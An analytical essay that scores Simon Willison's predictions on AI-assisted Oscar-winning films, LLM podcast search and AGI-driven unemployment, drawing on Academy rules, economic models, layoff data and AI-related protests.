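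The last of the three-year predictions is good LLM-based podcast search. The technology already exists, since software can transcribe speech cheaply and an LLM can find a passage from a vague description. Apple's podcast app has let listeners search an episode's transcript since 2024, but they need to know which episode to open. A good version would find a half-remembered remark in any of thousands of shows. The main obstacle is probably finding someone willing to pay to transcribe and index them all.

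## Six years: great art or mass unrest

Willison offered great art and mass unrest as alternative futures for January 2031. Cantrill jokingly asked whether the Oscar winner would come just before everyone set the computers on fire. The question was fair, because a film could win an Oscar in 2027 and the jobs could still disappear in 2030. Only the broader hope that art will be flourishing in 2031 conflicts with the unrest.

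### Why art might improve

In January 2025, Willison told Oxide and Friends that he had hardly seen any interesting AI art, and he blamed a lack of control. Someone who types a prompt into an image model can't be sure what it will produce. That is fine for amusement, but not for a director who wants the same shot again with one small change.

Willison thought the lack of social acceptance mattered more. Many talented artists had loudly rejected the tools, and he noticed that the term "AI" was becoming distasteful. He sympathized with artists who didn't want companies to train a model on their work without permission and then sell that model in competition with them.

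He expected six years to be long enough to solve both problems. But progress on control could make acceptance harder, since a more capable model trained on the same pictures is a bigger threat to the people who drew them.

His example of what might be possible was *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, a 2022 film that won seven Oscars. He credited its visual effects to a core team of five. According to VFX Voice's *The Art of Being Everything Everywhere All at Once*, six digital artists made nearly 500 shots, whereas a Marvel film would employ several hundred artists. Willison wondered what a team like that could do with the tools of 2031. He also thought Hollywood's business model had collapsed, and he hoped a wave of cheap, inventive independent films would follow, much as good companies had emerged from the dotcom crash.

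Nobody can measure great art, so on the podcast Willison added a prediction that people could check. He predicted that a film made partly with generative AI would win an Oscar and that nobody would be surprised. The ceremony is usually in March, so the last one before his deadline is in 2030.

### Was he eight years late?

On air, Willison said that *Everything Everywhere All at Once* "did not use AI stuff at all". Within days, during the recording of another podcast, the AI writer swyx told him that the film's makers had used software from the company Runway. Willison links to that podcast in *Simon Willison And SWYX Tell Us Where AI Is In 2025* (2025). He added a note to his post saying he was "eight years out". The film won its Oscars in March 2023, almost eight years before his deadline and nearly two years before he made the prediction.

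He probably gave in too quickly. In Amazon's *How AI tools are creating new possibilities for movies and visual design*, Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, explains that the effects artist Evan Halleck used the tool to separate rocks in a scene from the sand and dust moving around them. Artists traditionally do this work, called rotoscoping, by tracing an object's outline frame by frame. Valenzuela says the tool reduced days of work to minutes.

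A tool like this produces a mask, which marks each part of the picture as rock or not rock. The rocks on screen still come from the camera footage. Valenzuela defines generative AI tools as ones that generate new data, such as images, video or text, from patterns in existing data. A mask is new data in a loose sense, but by that standard a phone that draws a box around each face in a photograph also uses generative AI. Runway does make generative models, but it released its first video generator, Gen-1, in 2023, after the film had been in cinemas. So Willison's prediction had not already come true when he made it.

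### The Brutalist

The prediction stayed open for less than two months. On 2 March 2025 *The Brutalist*, about a Hungarian architect who emigrates to the United States, won Oscars for best actor, cinematography and original score, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Adrien Brody takes home his second Oscar* (2025).

Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones had learned their Hungarian lines with a dialect coach, but some sounds were still off. The production tried replacing parts of the dialogue with other actors' voices before turning to Respeecher, a program that makes one person's speech sound like another's. Dávid Jancsó, the film's Hungarian editor, fed in his own voice to correct particular sounds, according to WYSU's *Why an acting voice coach isn't angry about Adrien Brody's AI-assisted Oscar win* (2025). Respeecher produced new audio that neither actor had spoken, so it is generative AI by any ordinary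 definition.

It is less clear whether the film used AI-generated images. Brady Corbet, the director, denied that the production designer, Judy Becker, or her team had made the buildings with AI. But PC Gamer's *Film director clarifies that historical epic The Brutalist did use AI* cites a 2022 interview in which Becker said that an architecture consultant had used the image generator Midjourney to produce Brutalist-style structures for an illustrator to redraw. Both statements can be true if the generated pictures served only as inspiration. The use of AI for the voices is enough to satisfy the prediction either way.

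They also caused a row, so the "nobody is surprised" half of the prediction was wrong. Brody's win revived complaints that AI was replacing craftsmanship and would eliminate jobs. Jane Guyer Fujita, a dialect coach who teaches at New York University, wasn't angry. She pointed out that Brody had done the preparation, and that the AI work seemed to have created a few extra jobs for Hungarian voice artists. She compared the case to *Bohemian Rhapsody*, where the sound team mixed Freddie Mercury's singing into Rami Malek's performance and Malek still won best actor. *Emilia Pérez* drew milder criticism for altering performances with AI, according to TechRadar's *The Oscars' new AI rule provides a tentative green light*. Its star Zoe Saldaña won an Oscar the same night.

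Jancsó thought the industry should be able to discuss these tools openly. In No Film School's *How Did 'The Brutalist' Utilize AI in Post Production?*, he says that AI did nothing in the film "that hasn't been done before" but made the work faster, and that the filmmakers used it for small details they had no money or time to shoot. This fits Willison's hope for low-budget films, but falls short of the art he looked forward to in his post, which "could never have been achieved without" the tools.

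### Sinners

In 2026 *Sinners* won four Oscars, including best actor for Michael B. Jordan, who plays twin brothers. *One Battle After Another* won six, including best picture, according to ABC's *Oscars 2026 Winners* (2026). Nobody has disclosed using generative AI in *One Battle After Another*. The Ankler's *The Oscars' AI Lie* says AI tools probably cleaned up its dialogue and balanced its sound, but the film's representative did not reply.

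The makers of *Sinners* explained how they filmed Jordan as twins in befores & afters' *The art of twinning* (2025). For some shots, Jordan played one twin while a double, Percy Bell, stood in for the other. Right after the take, Jordan put on a ring of ten cameras that rested on his shoulders and filmed his head from many angles. The effects company Rising Sun Pictures trained a model on this footage to produce whatever views of his head it needed, then put them on Bell's body. At first the team replaced only the face, but Jordan recognized that the ears and hairline weren't his, so the company sometimes had to replace the whole head.

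This is much closer to generation than cutting out rocks is, because the model makes images that no camera took. Whether people call it generative AI depends partly on custom, since nobody typed a prompt. The method also partly addresses both of Willison's complaints, because the artists knew exactly which head they wanted and from which side, and the actor himself supplied the footage.

Even so, the team used it sparingly. A test showed that the double's body language gave him away, so they tried to film Jordan twice whenever he was standing still or more than his shoulders would be visible. The twins' first scene together, in which they pass a cigarette back and forth, took 18 takes with a camera crane that could repeat its movements exactly. Four specialists then combined the two performances. As a large studio production, the film also had a large crew rather than five people following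 YouTube tutorials.

The Ankler argues that the debate moved on after *The Brutalist*, and that Hollywood now rewards the technology as long as it comes with prestige. The Academy did not require producers to disclose their use of AI, so the lack of controversy over *Sinners* is hard to interpret. Voters may have accepted the technique, which is what Willison predicted, or they may have thought of it as ordinary visual effects or never heard of it.

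### What the Academy allows

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, wrote its first rule on generative AI for the 2026 ceremony. Under its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*, such tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination, and voters are to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative work.

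The rules for films released in 2026 are stricter. The Academy now accepts only acting roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and only screenplays by human authors. It may also ask how a film used generative AI. The acting rule excludes Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actor" whose Instagram account had carried a post in March about looking forward to going to the Oscars, according to Michigan Public's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026). It also excludes an AI-generated performance by Val Kilmer, who died in 2025, according to The Independent's *Oscars cracking down on AI in latest awards update* (2026).

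Daniel Binns, a film scholar quoted in RMIT's *Oscars to prohibit AI-generated content, but most mainstream films already use it*, notes that the rules don't restrict AI in the rest of production. Brody and Jordan would presumably still qualify, since both performed their roles themselves.

The Oscar half of the prediction came true almost six years early. The other half, that the use of AI would be uncontroversial, has not come true, at least for acting and writing, where AI is contentious enough for the Academy to ban it. For effects and sound, the lack of controversy over AI in *Sinners* suggests that Willison may be right well before 2030. The Academy's rules could also help his prediction come true, because a clear list of what is forbidden makes other uses look normal.

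### If machines can do almost any job

In Willison's pessimistic prediction, AI can do almost any job that now needs a human, so employers use it, most people lose their wages, and only the government can replace that income. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had backed an experiment with universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Willison replied that the United States "can't even figure out universal healthcare", and on air he called a basic income within six years a total joke. He expected a "Butlerian Jihad", named after the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

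Willison doubted that AGI would arrive by then. Cantrill said he would take the opposite view of how likely this future was, but he didn't argue for it.

The comparison with healthcare is the weakest step in the argument. Most Americans already have health insurance, so a majority can live with the failure to cover everyone. If a majority lost their jobs, many would also lose the insurance they get through their employer, and politicians would be under much more pressure to act. Congress showed that it can hand out cash quickly in an emergency when it sent most adults three payments, worth up to $3,200 in total, in 2020 and 2021. But those payments were temporary, and a basic income would have to last.

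In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo makes the same assumption, that computers can do all economically valuable work, but reaches a less gloomy conclusion about wages. In his model, people may keep some jobs that growth doesn't depend on, and their wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Wages need not fall to zero, but labor's share of national income shrinks toward zero as the economy grows.

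That matters for a basic income. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy produces 100 and workers get 60 of it. If output grows to 500 and workers still get 60, a tax of about 14% on the other 440 would double their income. A basic income would be much easier to fund than it is now, and the difficulty would be getting the owners of the computers to agree. But Restrepo's model describes where an economy ends up, while Willison is worried about the next few years.

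In January 2026, Willison made a more hopeful argument alongside his forecast that typing code will stop being a paid job. He raised the Jevons paradox, in which something becomes so much cheaper to use that people use more of it in total. If AI cuts the cost of software to a tenth, customers might want ten times as much, and programmers would keep their incomes. He wrote that the more he programmed with AI, the less he feared for his job, because everything apart from typing the code still took great skill.

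That is a good reason for hope while AI lacks some of the skill. But it doesn't address his own prediction, in which AI can do almost any job and so could also meet the extra demand.

### How to score an "if"

In formal logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Scored that way, Willison's prediction would be correct if AGI never came. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance of causing mass unrest if it does. The prediction fails only if AGI comes and unrest doesn't, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. The forecaster would therefore give the prediction a 90% chance of being correct, despite having no idea whether AGI would cause unrest.

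The prediction works better as a bet that is void if there is no AGI by January 2031. If there is, the bet depends only on what happened next. Some unrest is likely in any six years, so to count, it would have to be unusually widespread and related to jobs. January 2031 could also be too early to judge, because AI might become capable of almost any job in late 2030 and employers would still need years to put it to work.

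### Jobs, forecasts and protests so far

US unemployment was low in November 2026, at 4.0%. But hiring had stalled, and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than 1.5 million total US layoffs in an ordinary month. The count relies on companies' own explanations and leaves out people who were never hired. Goldman also estimates that data centers have added 319,000 construction jobs above trend.

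Forecasts of AGI vary widely, partly because people are forecasting different things. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Willison's version of AGI also covers a lot of manual work. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. The two estimates are compatible, and if both are right, Willison's condition will probably not hold by January 2031, even though many people will say that AGI has arrived.

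Protests against AI have mostly been small or about something other than unemployment. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and others did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London, but they wanted to stop a race to build superintelligence. A few months earlier, people in Los Angeles set fire to driverless Waymo taxis during protests against immigration raids. The closest match to Willison's fear came before his prediction, in 2023, when Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike partly over AI and their jobs. They returned to work with contracts that limited its use.
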